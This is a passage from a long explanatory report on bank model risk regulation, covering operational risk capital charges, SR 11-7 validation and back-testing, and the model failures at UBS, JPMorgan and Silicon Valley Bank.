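The Federal Reserve's own research gives reason to question the decision to ignore a bank's past losses. Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis found in *The Information Value of Past Losses in Operational Risk* (2023) that past operational losses help to predict future ones, even after controlling for a wide range of a bank's financial characteristics. They suggest that losses reflect traits that are hard to observe directly, such as the quality of controls, the risk culture and the bank's appetite for risk. They also found that the number of past losses generally predicts future losses better than their size does. The Risk Accounting Standards Board, a body that promotes standard measures of operational risk, summarises these results in its letter to the agencies, *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk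 Sensitivity* (2026). The letter also cites a 2018 note in which Migueis accepted that past losses and income may be predictive, but questioned whether a backward-looking charge can be stable and respond to current risks.

The earlier worked example helps explain why the number of losses is more informative than their total. A business with 10 losses a year will have about 100 in ten years, give or take 10, so a business with twice as many will stand out. The total is far less stable: with lognormal losses and σ = 2.5, the standard deviation of the ten-year total is about 2.3 times its average. One loss can outweigh all the others, so two businesses with identical risk will often have very different totals.

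The internal loss multiplier uses the total amount of a bank's losses. In the US records from 2004, 0.4% of losses made up 67% of the money lost, so a few events could dominate a bank's loss component. The PRA's doubts about rare, severe losses are compatible with what Curti and Migueis found. A bank's loss record contains useful information, but the Basel multiplier relies on the less predictive part of it. A multiplier based on the number of losses would fit the evidence better, though banks could reduce that number by merging several losses into one event. Frequent card fraud may also reveal little about the chance of a multibillion-dollar settlement, the kind of loss that capital is mainly meant to cover.

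The evidence on size is also mixed. The US agencies believe that operational risk generally grows faster than business volume, which is why the rates rise from 12% to 18%. But two banks in the same business can have similar volumes and different risks. The Risk Accounting Standards Board compares two payment platforms with similar income. One runs on ageing systems, reconciles its records by hand and has unresolved critical audit findings, while the other has modern, well-tested controls. A charge based on income may be the same for both.

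If past losses are informative because they reflect the quality of controls, supervisors could observe the controls directly. The Risk Accounting Standards Board proposes a trial in which banks would report a few standard indicators in broad bands, such as the results of control tests and how long known problems have gone unfixed. Supervisors would check whether these predict the number of losses in the next period, after accounting for the bank's size, income and three-year loss record. The indicators would not affect capital during the trial, so banks would have less reason to manipulate them. The AMA had required banks to use similar control factors, but nobody had established that they predicted losses. The board has an interest in such measures, but its proposal is specific enough that the trial could show the information is not worth collecting.

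### Models in stress tests and Pillar 2

The Federal Reserve still uses operational risk models in its stress tests, which estimate how much capital each large bank would lose in a severe downturn. The result determines the bank's stress capital buffer, which is added to its minimum capital requirement and is at least 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank whose capital falls into the buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses. The projected losses include operational losses, and the Risk Accounting Standards Board notes that the Federal Reserve estimates them with a model of the loss distribution.

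The important difference from the AMA is that the Federal Reserve, rather than each bank, does the modelling. Every bank faces the same method, and none can lower its requirement by choosing a convenient curve. But the Federal Reserve has no more data on catastrophic losses than the industry as a whole, and any error in its model affects every bank at once. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), the economist Francisco Covas told the governors that staff had adjusted the operational risk models where they thought these were "not fit for purpose" or had very significant concerns.

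Those adjustments would reduce the projected losses, partly to answer Waller's complaint about counting the same risk twice. Aiken and colleagues expected the lower stress losses and the new charge to leave the combined requirements for operational and market risk roughly unchanged. However, the agencies estimate that requirements for operational risk alone would rise by about 14.9%, a figure the Bank Policy Institute quotes in its letter. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to finalise the reforms. The Board will now seek comments on its models and scenarios every year and average the results over two years.

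The Bank Policy Institute argues that the new charge and the stress test together still require too much capital. In 2008, the worst year in ORX's data, operational losses at eight of the nine banks that would have to use the new formula came to 15.5% of their revenue. The charge and the stress test would together require capital equal to 20.9% of revenue. The trade groups ask the agencies to apply the 12% rate to banks of every size. This would cut operational risk-weighted assets by $272 billion, which would reduce required capital by about $22 billion at the 8% minimum.

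The comparison favors the critics in one way, because ORX assigns a loss to the year of the underlying event. The 2008 figure therefore includes settlements that banks paid over many years, and the true loss in any single year was smaller. But the comparison also works against the critics, because the worst year in about two decades is a far weaker test than the 1-in-1,000 standard that the AMA was supposed to meet. The figure also combines eight banks, and a bank that loses several times its share cannot draw on the capital of the other seven.

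Other countries leave more to Pillar 2. The PRA uses it to deal with banks whose past losses are unusually large. Banks everywhere can keep their models for internal planning, and the US agencies accept that models may be useful for that. A supervisor can consider a model's results alongside other evidence without making the bank's capital depend on them. But outsiders cannot easily check the supervisor's judgement, and the Basel Committee withdrew the AMA partly to make banks' ratios more comparable.

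### Whether to charge capital at all

Karen Petrou, who runs Federal Financial Analytics, opposed the 2023 proposal, arguing that capital is the wrong remedy for operational risk. She compares a bank to a household that expects power cuts. Savings for fresh groceries are useful, but a generator is essential, and the household may be unable to afford one if it keeps saving for groceries. In her view, supervisors should make banks spend on resilient systems and better controls. She also argues that fraud in a business a bank has since closed is a poor guide to future fraud, and that the agencies ignored insurance and the methods insurers use to price such risks.

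The comparison is misleading because capital is not cash set aside, and a bank can spend money raised from shareholders on a backup data centre. Capital is costly because shareholders' money is usually more expensive than borrowed money, which may make a bank less willing to lend or invest. Petrou is right that capital does nothing to keep a payment system running, and it won't prevent fraud either.

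But much of banks' operational risk losses come from legal settlements and fines. Once a bank owes billions for past misconduct, better controls cannot reduce the loss, and capital determines whether shareholders or creditors bear it. Insurance might help, but US regulators have long doubted that insurers would pay large claims promptly. Petrou's argument is therefore strongest for system failures and weakest for legal risk. Even for legal risk, it is a good reason not to treat a capital charge as a substitute for supervising a bank's controls.

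Supervisors can defend a crude charge without claiming that it measures risk accurately. All banks face operational losses, and a standard formula gives each bank some capacity to absorb them without rewarding the one that builds the most favourable model. The Risk Accounting Standards Board, which wants better measurement, supports removing the models for this reason. But this defence doesn't justify a very complex formula. Travis Hill, who voted against the 2023 proposal and now chairs the FDIC, saw merit in including operational risk in capital rules in some form but doubted that a "risk-sensitive" charge tracks the risk. In *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Risk-Based Capital Proposals* (2026), he supports the new version but repeats his doubts and asks for comments on a simpler method.

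The agencies have raised two simpler possibilities, a charge on total assets and a charge on gross income. An asset-based charge would be stable and easy to calculate, but it could miss risks in custody and payments, which need few assets. A charge on gross income would bring back the main weakness of the basic indicator approach, because a bank's requirement could fall after a bad year.

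## 2000–2011: Guidance on model risk without a required number

### The OCC's bulletin of 2000

In May 2000, while the Basel Committee was still designing a capital charge for operational risk, the OCC wrote to all national banks about the dangers of relying on computer models. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000) describes cases in which managers relied on wrong prices or exposure estimates, or read too much into a model's results, and seriously harmed their bank's profits and reputation. In many more cases, banks misused a model and avoided large losses only by luck. The OCC called this problem "model risk". It asked banks to validate their models but not to hold extra capital.

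The bulletin sets out three kinds of check. Someone independent of the model's builders reviews its logic, the bank compares the model's results with those of other models, and the bank compares the model's predictions with what then happens. A mortgage lender's model, for example, predicts how many borrowers will repay early when interest rates change. The OCC wanted banks to compare such predictions with actual repayments every month. If the predictions were consistently too high or too low for several months, the model was biased.

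The OCC also warned that staff could use a model to hide bad news. A modest change in the assumed volatility of interest rates can raise the estimated value of a derivative or lower a bank's estimated exposure, and senior managers are unlikely to notice. The OCC therefore wanted someone independent to approve every change to a model. It also said that models bought from vendors needed checking, despite the belief that they had already "met the market test". Banks that checked them often found material errors.

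The OCC left senior managers to decide how much validation was worth its cost. But it warned that managing risks with unvalidated models was "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice", which is a ground for action against a bank. At a 2006 workshop on validating credit models, it warned that using such models to calculate capital requirements increased model risk and made validation more important (OCC, 2006).

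### A model failure at UBS

The financial crisis exposed failures of the kind the OCC had described. UBS, a large Swiss bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on securities backed by risky US mortgages. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), about half of this came from "super senior" slices of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities built from pools of other debt securities. Owners of these slices are the last to bear losses, and rating agencies gave the slices their top rating, AAA.

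UBS held about $50 billion of them by mid-2007. Because of the rating, its value-at-risk model treated them as almost free of risk, so UBS had to hold little capital against them. Its reports to senior managers also omitted positions that it regarded as hedged, although some of the hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. Hedges of that kind on $50 billion of securities would have paid at most $2 billion, whereas UBS wrote down $21.7 billion.

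The mistake was to assume that a AAA-rated CDO would behave like a AAA-rated company or government bond. When the mortgage market fell, losses could quickly wipe out the lower slices and reach the top one. UBS's stress tests and risk reports relied on the same optimistic assumptions as its value-at-risk model, so they gave no independent warning. Staff had considered harsher assumptions but rejected them as unrealistic. The Swiss regulator found that the bank's governing bodies had not challenged the stress scenarios enough.

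Other banks made similar mistakes. In late 2007, seven supervisory agencies from five countries, including the Federal Reserve and the OCC, reviewed 11 large financial firms. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) found that the firms that coped better used many different risk measures, changed their assumptions quickly and questioned the values they put on complex securities. The evidence is limited because the supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they judged their practices, and the crisis was not over. But the findings fit the more detailed record at UBS. The agencies promised to review their guidance and strengthen it where necessary.

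### SR 11-7: what a model is and how it can do harm

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued their joint guidance on 4 April 2011. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), applies the guidance to every bank the Federal Reserve supervises, allowing for each bank's size, complexity and how much it uses models. The FDIC adopted the same guidance in June 2017, according to the OCC (2026).

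SR 11-7 extends the 2000 advice on validation to cover the whole life of a model. It defines a model as a quantitative method that uses theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be partly or entirely expert judgement, as long as the output is a number. A bank that asks its managers to imagine severe lawsuits and converts their answers into a loss distribution is therefore using a model. Purely qualitative methods fall outside the definition, though the Federal Reserve and the OCC expect banks to control them rigorously.

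Under the guidance, the harm from models includes poor business decisions and damage to a bank's reputation as well as financial losses. Model risk comes mainly from error and misuse. Errors can enter through the theory, the data, the calculations or the computer code. A bank may misuse a sound model deliberately, by extending it to a new product, or without noticing, because its customers or markets have changed. UBS did something similar when it used a rating scale that worked for ordinary bonds to measure the risk of CDOs.

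Under the guidance, developers should start by stating clearly what the model is for. They should show that the data suit that purpose, justify any substitute data, compare their approach with alternatives and document their choices well enough for an outsider to follow. They should also test the model with extreme inputs and under unusual conditions to find out where it stops working.

People who use a model every day can find faults that its developers missed, but the agencies warn against relying on these users. A manager will probably question a model that makes her department look risky and accept one that makes it look safe. Users may also conclude that model risk is low simply because decisions based on the model have turned out well so far.

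### The three parts of validation

A bank should validate a model before first using it, review it at least once a year, and validate any important change to it. SR 11-7 divides validation into three parts.

The first is an evaluation of conceptual soundness, in which validators assess whether the model's design makes sense and the evidence supports it. They examine the theory, assumptions and data, and run their own tests. One test is sensitivity analysis, which involves changing an input slightly to see how much the output changes. An unexpectedly large change can mean the model is unstable. The operational risk model in the earlier example would have raised this concern, since a 12% increase in its tail parameter tripled the capital estimate.

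The second part is ongoing monitoring. Staff check that the data are still accurate and that nobody has altered the code without permission. They also compare the model's results with a benchmark, such as a vendor's model or a slower but more precise calculation. They should investigate any difference, though it does not prove the model wrong. Similar results can give false comfort if both models rely on the same wrong assumption, such as that house prices will not fall.

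Monitoring also covers overrides, when staff reject or change a model's output. Suppose a credit model turns down 1,000 applicants, and loan officers approve 200 of them anyway. If those 200 repay as reliably as the applicants the model accepted, the officers know something the model leaves out. The agencies regard frequent or consistently successful overrides as a sign that the model needs revision.

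The third part, outcomes analysis, compares a model's outputs with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which makes this comparison over a period not used to build the model. If results repeatedly fall outside the range the bank has set, the bank should adjust or rebuild the model. It should then run the old and new versions side by side, because a revised model that predicts no better than the original probably needs more work.

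### A validation with 250 outcomes

Outcomes analysis works best for trading models, because a bank can compare each 99% value-at-risk estimate with the next day's result. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions, or losses larger than the estimate.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sorts the results into three zones. With up to four exceptions, the model is in the green zone and the supervisor normally does nothing. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the bank usually needs more capital unless it can show the model is sound. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the supervisor presumes the model is faulty and raises the multiplier that converts value-at-risk into required capital from three to four. The current standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps the same three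 ranges.

If the days are independent and each has probability p of an exception, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

Pr[K = k] = C(250, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>250−k</sup>

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The Committee's probabilities, which come from this formula, show how well the test separates good models from bad ones:

| Share of days on which losses really exceed the estimate | Expected exceptions | Chance of 0–4 (green) | Chance of 5–9 (yellow) | Chance of 10 or more (red) |
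|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model almost never lands in the red zone, so a bank with ten exceptions cannot plausibly blame bad luck. But many poor models also stay out of the red zone. One that is wrong on 3% of days has a 78% chance of doing so, although its estimates would be about a fifth too low if trading results followed a bell curve. The Committee found no single threshold that would catch most bad models without also rejecting many good ones, so it created the yellow zone. Four years of data would usually be enough to tell an accurate model from one that is wrong on 3% of days, because the first would average 10 exceptions and the second 30.

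UBS failed the test by a wide margin, reporting 29 exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008, even though it had by then removed its most troubled US mortgage positions from the calculation. According to the Risk.net article *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, the bank explained that value-at-risk was not "an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions". A one-day estimate is of little use for a security the bank may be unable to sell for months.

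The test gave little warning. Another Risk.net article, *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, reported that sixteen of the exceptions came in the third quarter of 2007 and were the bank's first since 1998. An accurate model would have produced about 21 exceptions between the start of 1999 and mid-2007, and the chance of it producing none was less than one in a billion. UBS's estimates had apparently been too high while markets were calm, and they proved far too low when markets became turbulent. The Basel zones penalise only models that underestimate losses, so years without an exception count as green.

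UBS based its estimates on five years of market movements, or about 1,250 trading days, so the 99% figure depended on roughly the 13 worst days. The estimate still largely reflected the calm years until about a dozen very volatile days had entered the record. The capital penalty would also have made little difference where it mattered most, on the super senior CDOs. Raising the multiplier from three to four adds a third to the charge, and the charge on those CDOs was very small.

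Still, the test produced clear evidence within months, but only because outcomes arrived daily. Collecting 250 outcomes would take almost 21 years for a model of monthly losses and 250 years for a model of yearly losses. The market risk charge was based on ten-day losses, which give only 25 separate results a year. The Committee chose to test one-day estimates instead, mainly because banks change their positions so much in ten days that the comparison would mean little. No such test could come close to checking the AMA's target, a yearly loss with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

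Under SR 11-7, banks should still back-test models with long horizons, but they should also use "early warning" measures that start soon after a model goes into use. A bank that forecasts mortgage defaults over ten years could count missed payments after six months. This helps if early missed payments predict later defaults. Small, frequent operational losses may not predict a rare and enormous one.

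### When a bank cannot measure the error

SR 11-7 does not rule out using a model that a bank lacks the data to validate beforehand. In that case, the bank should record the gap, tell users and senior managers about it, and compensate with other controls, such as restricting what the model is used for, giving its output less weight, or requiring staff to consult other models as well.

The agencies also recommend reporting a range instead of a single figure, to avoid what they call "spurious precision". In the operational risk example, ten years of losses gave a range from €66 million to €870 million. A manager who saw that range would know not to base a close decision on the estimate. But a capital requirement has to be one number. US banks required to use the AMA could follow the guidance in their own planning, but they could not reduce their use of an unstable capital model.

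Another option is conservatism, which means choosing assumptions or adjustments to make the result more severe. SR 11-7 calls this prudent in general and accepts that a bank may hold extra capital against model risk, but gives several reasons not to rely on conservatism. An assumption that is cautious today may not be cautious in five years. Users who think a model always exaggerates may start to ignore it. A safety margin can also become an excuse not to fix the model, and in a complex model it may not have the expected effect.

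The agencies give the example of a bank that picks an extreme point on a distribution it has estimated wrongly. In the operational risk example, suppose the bank estimates the tail parameter σ at 2.15 when the true value is 2.5. It sets aside enough to cover a loss that would occur once in 10,000 years according to its model, instead of once in 1,000. The bank appears to be ten times as cautious as the rules require, but under the single-loss approximation it sets aside only about €211 million, less than the €240 million it needs to meet the ordinary standard with the true σ. In SR 11-7, the agencies therefore ask banks that call a model conservative to define and measure the conservatism, for instance with sensitivity tests.

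### Effective challenge and who provides it

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", critical review by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. The agencies say it depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if they did not build the model and their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. They need enough technical skill to understand the model and enough knowledge of the business to see how staff will use it. They also need authority and the backing of senior managers to make others act on their findings.

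UBS had some competent reviewers, but they lacked influence. Its internal auditors told a risk committee that AAA-rated CDOs could lose value suddenly, but the investigators found no sign that anyone followed this up. The committee asked for a deeper analysis of the investment bank's positions, but it arrived after the crisis had begun. Incentives were also poor. Traders saw risk control as tedious and obstructive, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found a tendency to do it as quickly and sparingly as possible.

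Separate reporting lines can support independence, but the agencies prefer to judge independence by results. Developers may do some of the validation if an independent person reviews it critically. A bank can show that its validators have influence by pointing to models it changed because of a validation.

SR 11-7 divides responsibility for model risk across the bank. The board of directors approves the policies, or delegates their approval, and makes sure model risk stays within the board's tolerance. Senior managers run the system and report to the board. Each model has an owner, usually in the business that uses it, who answers for its performance. Risk control staff oversee validation and can restrict a model's use. Internal auditors check whether the whole system works, without repeating the validation.

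The bank should also keep an inventory of all its models, including those from vendors, those in development and those recently retired. Each entry should give the model's purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. A vendor may refuse to reveal its code, so the bank may have to rely more on sensitivity tests and benchmarks. The bank should also compare the vendor model's predictions with the bank's own results, and it needs a plan in case the vendor stops supporting the model.

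An inventory of a bank's models can reveal risks that validating each model separately would miss. If the models that price a bank's mortgages, set its loan loss reserves and run its stress tests all use the same forecast of house prices, a bad forecast will make all three wrong at once. SR 11-7 asks banks to consider this aggregate risk, which arises from shared data, assumptions and methods, and from models that feed into one another. It offers no method for adding up the risks of separate models, but a bank that records each model's inputs can at least see which models are likely to fail at the same time.

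### Judging the process instead of the amount

SR 11-7 tells banks to "assess the magnitude" of model risk but provides no formula or unit. The supervisor examines how the bank looks for errors and what it does when it finds them. The OCC had worked this way since 2000. At the 2006 workshop, the OCC told bankers that models are imperfect, so their users need a process to control the risk that a model is not good enough. The workshop's closing slides, *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models*, describe validation as the bank's job and "not a 'pass-fail' test".

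Guidance without a required number suits model risk. A bank's models do different jobs, so their errors have no common scale. A forecast should be accurate, while a credit score mainly has to rank borrowers in the right order. Any total for model risk would also have to come from another model, with its own errors. If supervisors had tied capital requirements to that total, banks would have had the same reason to keep it low as they had with their operational risk estimates. Examiners can instead check whether a bank tested a model's assumptions, which doesn't require waiting decades for a rare loss.

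A bank can have all the usual procedures and still miss a huge risk. UBS had risk controllers, internal auditors and stress tests, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that obvious errors in its control processes did not explain the write-downs. Supervisors had missed the danger too. An examiner who visited in 2006 and checked only that reviews were taking place might well have been satisfied, but would have learned more by asking which models or assumptions the bank had changed because of a review. Even that answer can be ambiguous, because a bank may seldom change its models either because its reviewers are timid or because the models are good.

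## 2012–2025: How examiners applied the model risk guidance

Nine months after regulators issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, approved a new value-at-risk model for a trading unit that had just helped push the bank over its risk limit. The model halved the unit's reported risk, and the unit lost about $6.2 billion over the following months.

### JPMorgan's new model

The unit was the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The press nicknamed one trader the London Whale because his positions were so big.

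The bank's Management Task Force published its account in January 2013. It put much of the blame on junior staff and on people who had already left. Fortune (2013) quoted Harvey Pitt, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, who thought it potentially "foolish in the extreme" to let a JPMorgan executive lead the bank's review. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) followed in March from the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which could demand emails and testimony. It was much harder on senior managers and on the OCC, but the two accounts agree on the main faults in the model.

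In January 2012 the CIO's growing positions helped push the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million. Senior managers approved a temporary limit of $140 million. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) acknowledges that the bank raised the limit because it expected the new model to produce a lower figure. The bank approved the model at the end of the month, and the CIO's value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions. They kept adding to them, and by the Senate's count the portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

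The model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. Fortune describes an overworked employee in London who pasted in the wrong figures. A formula was also wrong. The modeller meant to divide each price change by the average of the old and new prices, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which is twice the average, so every measured movement was halved. The Task Force thought this had probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the value-at-risk. The error may not explain the whole fall, because the new model also used a different method from the old one.

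In May the bank dropped the model and returned to the previous one. It restated the CIO's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

A bank that followed SR 11-7 closely would have had several chances to catch the problem:

| What SR 11-7 recommends | What JPMorgan did |
|---|---|
| Skilled developers build and test the model | The modeller had never built a value-at-risk model and did not get the help he asked for |
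| Independent validators have enough standing to hold a model back | Reviewers worked under pressure to finish and relied on limited back-tests by the CIO itself |
| Staff control data and code | Employees moved data between spreadsheets by hand |
| Staff investigate large differences from a benchmark | Managers had expected the lower figure and accepted it |

The bank also calculated a "comprehensive risk measure", an estimate of the 99.9% quantile of the portfolio's yearly loss. In early 2012 it came to $6.3 billion. According to the Senate inquiry, a senior risk manager in the CIO dismissed the result as "garbage". The eventual loss was close to this figure, though partly by luck, since a quantile is not a forecast. The people who saw the result should still have been worried enough to look for an explanation, because it was plainly inconsistent with the bank's value-at-risk of $66 million,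 a 95% quantile of daily losses. If losses followed a bell curve and the days were independent, that value-at-risk would translate into a yearly 99.9% quantile of about $2 billion, about a third of the comprehensive risk measure.

The Senate inquiry counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. The OCC received reports of breaches and knew that a new model was coming, but it did not question the sudden drop in risk. A Federal Reserve team had recommended a full examination of the CIO years earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG (2014)), but the examination never took place.

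An examiner could have seen the problem without understanding the model, by asking why a unit's risk had halved just after it broke a limit and comparing the old model's figures with the new ones. Regulators acted forcefully only after the loss. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) reports that the bank accepted formal orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC in January 2013, and that its board would receive more systematic reports on significant model risk and model approvals. That autumn the bank agreed to pay about $920 million in penalties to US and British regulators.

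### Deposit assumptions at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. Its assets had grown from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It had put much of the money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

Banks often measure this danger by the economic value of equity, which is the value of what the bank owns minus the value of what it owes, recalculated for a given change in interest rates. The result depends heavily on how long the bank expects depositors to stay. A deposit that stays for years at a low interest rate becomes more valuable to the bank as market rates rise, which offsets losses on its bonds. But most depositors can leave whenever they like, so the length of their stay is a modelling assumption.

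Imagine a bank with $200 billion of assets, $185 billion of deposits and $15 billion of equity. Its assets have a duration of four years, which means that they lose roughly 4% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise. If rates rise by two points, the assets lose $16 billion. The damage to equity then depends on the duration the bank assumes for its deposits:

| Assumed duration of deposits | Offsetting gain on deposits | Loss of equity |
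|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $11.1 billion | $4.9 billion (33%) |
| 3.5 years | $13.0 billion | $3.1 billion (20%) |
| Zero (everyone leaves at once) | None | $16 billion (over 100%) |

If the bank's internal limit is a loss of 25% of equity, the bank can bring a larger projected loss under that limit by assuming that depositors will stay six months longer.

SVB did much the same. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* mentions a supervisory report for the end of 2021 that found the bank in breach of its own limits on economic value of equity. In April 2022 SVB assumed a longer duration for its deposits, which reduced its measured risk. It cited a consultant's study and its own analysis, but the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure judged the change poorly supported because the bank had little relevant history, its deposits had grown very fast and its customers were unusual.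 The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* adds that the bank removed hedges against rising rates. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day.

In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, supervisors noted weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower its rating for this risk, but the bank failed before they had finished. CCUL, a credit union association, notes in its summary of the review that SVB had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. Yet supervisors had rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021.

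The Federal Reserve criticised its staff for continuing to gather evidence in search of consensus. It also blamed a policy of reducing the burden on banks and demanding more proof from supervisors, which made staff reluctant to press their concerns. A prompt objection to the deposit assumption would have put the breach back in front of the board a year before the run. It might not have saved SVB, because the bank would still have had the bonds and a group of large, uninsured depositors who could leave together.

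JPMorgan and SVB each changed a model when it showed too much risk, which lowered the figure without reducing the risk. SR 11-7 already included advice to run old and new versions of a model side by side. Examiners could have made more use of that advice by treating any change that removed a breach as suspect until the bank explained why the two versions' results differed.

### Evidence that banks bias their estimates

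Two failures are too few to show how common such changes are. Researchers have better evidence on credit risk. Banks calculate required capital from each borrower's estimated probability of default, and defaults are frequent enough to check the estimates.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, used records of individual loans in Germany. German banks introduced their own models in stages after Basel II, so some loans came under the models while others were still under standard formulas. In an earlier version, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans made under the models defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the standard formulas, yet had significantly lower risk weights.

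Such errors greatly reduce the capital a bank must hold. Under the Basel formula for a typical company loan (a 45% loss if the borrower defaults and two and a half years to repayment), a default probability of 1% gives a risk weight of about 92%. If the bank reports 0.5% instead, the risk weight is about 70%, and it must hold a quarter less capital.

Behn and colleagues found that banks charged higher interest rates on loans made under the models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier and had not simply made honest estimates before a run of bad years. The published version adds that banks with more to gain underreported risk more. Large banks, the ones that could afford the models, obtained lower capital charges and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller rivals. The bias occurred even though German supervisors had to approve a model before a bank could use it to calculate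 capital requirements.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, tested banks' risk estimates for bias without waiting for defaults. They compared different banks' estimates for syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same company together. The estimates should be similar because the borrower is the same, but banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern held after allowing for lasting differences between banks, and it was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge.

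In a 2014 version, Plosser and Santos report differences in the average default probability of up to one percentage point, enough to raise the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets on a typical loan portfolio by as much as 33%. A bank with $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would then appear to have a ratio of 13.3% instead of 10%. Slides on the same research, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, report a maximum reduction in risk-weighted assets of 20%, which would raise the example bank's ratio to 12.5%. These figures are upper limits and reveal little about the average bank.

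The errors in weakly capitalised banks' estimates tended to go in the direction that helped those banks, whereas poor modelling alone would produce errors in both directions. These banks might also have had worse models. Plosser and Santos found that weakly capitalised banks' estimates explained loan prices less well than those of stronger banks, so the estimates contained less information.

Supervisors can make the same comparison, because they can see the estimates of all the banks in a syndicate. The comparison works even for borrowers that almost never default, but it cannot show which bank is right, and it would miss a bias that all the banks share.

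### The European review of internal models

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, went much further than comparing estimates. In 2016 it began a targeted review of the models that banks use to calculate capital for credit risk, market risk and counterparty risk (the risk that the other side of a derivative contract fails to pay). Its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019, according to the ECB (2021), which called the review the largest project its supervisors had undertaken.

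The ECB's investigators made more than 5,000 findings, about 25 per investigation, and estimated that a third of these had a material effect on a bank's required capital, governance or risk control. The worst problems in credit models were in estimates of the share of a loan that a bank loses when the borrower defaults. The ECB found serious weaknesses in these estimates in almost all its credit risk investigations. This share is harder to estimate than the probability of default, because banks see it only for borrowers who have defaulted, and recoveries can take years.

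The ECB ordered banks to correct the faults by set deadlines. The ECB (2021) estimated that this raised risk-weighted assets by 12%, or about €275 billion, across the models it had investigated. At the 8% minimum capital ratio, banks need another €22 billion of capital to cover the increase. GlobalCapital reported that banks' common equity ratios were expected to fall by 0.71 percentage points.

The ECB described the increase as risk that banks had underestimated. That fits the research on biased estimates, but the total does not prove it. A supervisor worried about bank failures has more reason to correct a model that underestimates risk than one that overestimates it. Some of the increase may also have been a safety margin for poor data. A fair test would compare how well the corrected models and the old ones predicted later defaults and losses.

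The ECB could impose these changes because the law sets conditions for using a model to calculate capital. SR 11-7 covered many models that have no direct effect on required capital, such as those used to price securities or decide who gets a loan. Most of these models have no equivalent of risk-weighted assets that a supervisor could raise by 12%.

### The British principles

Britain chose a framework closer to SR 11-7. In SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to treat model risk as "a risk discipline in its own right" and sets out five principles. They cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the harm when a model performs badly. The principles took effect on 17 May 2024.

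Most of this would have been familiar to an American examiner. The British definition of a model is wider than SR 11-7's, though, because it includes quantitative methods with qualitative output, such as a rating of "high" or "low". Banks must also rank their models by importance and complexity and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. If a manager adjusts a model's output by hand, the bank should justify and review the adjustment.

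Like SR 11-7, the principles set no limit on a bank's model risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority consulted on a wider scope, but its *PS6/23* (2023) limited the final text to firms approved to use internal models to calculate some of their capital requirements. This spares smaller firms the cost of complying. It also leaves out firms that have no approved capital model but rely heavily on models to price loans or forecast deposits, the kind of model that hid the risk at SVB.

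### Putting a number on model risk

Some researchers have tried to measure what SR 11-7 left to judgement. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Daníelsson, James and colleagues, 2016) applies several common methods of estimating risk to the same market data and divides the highest estimate by the lowest. A ratio of 1 means the methods agree, and a ratio of 3 means a bank could triple its reported risk by changing methods. The estimates were similar in calm periods but diverged sharply in market turmoil.

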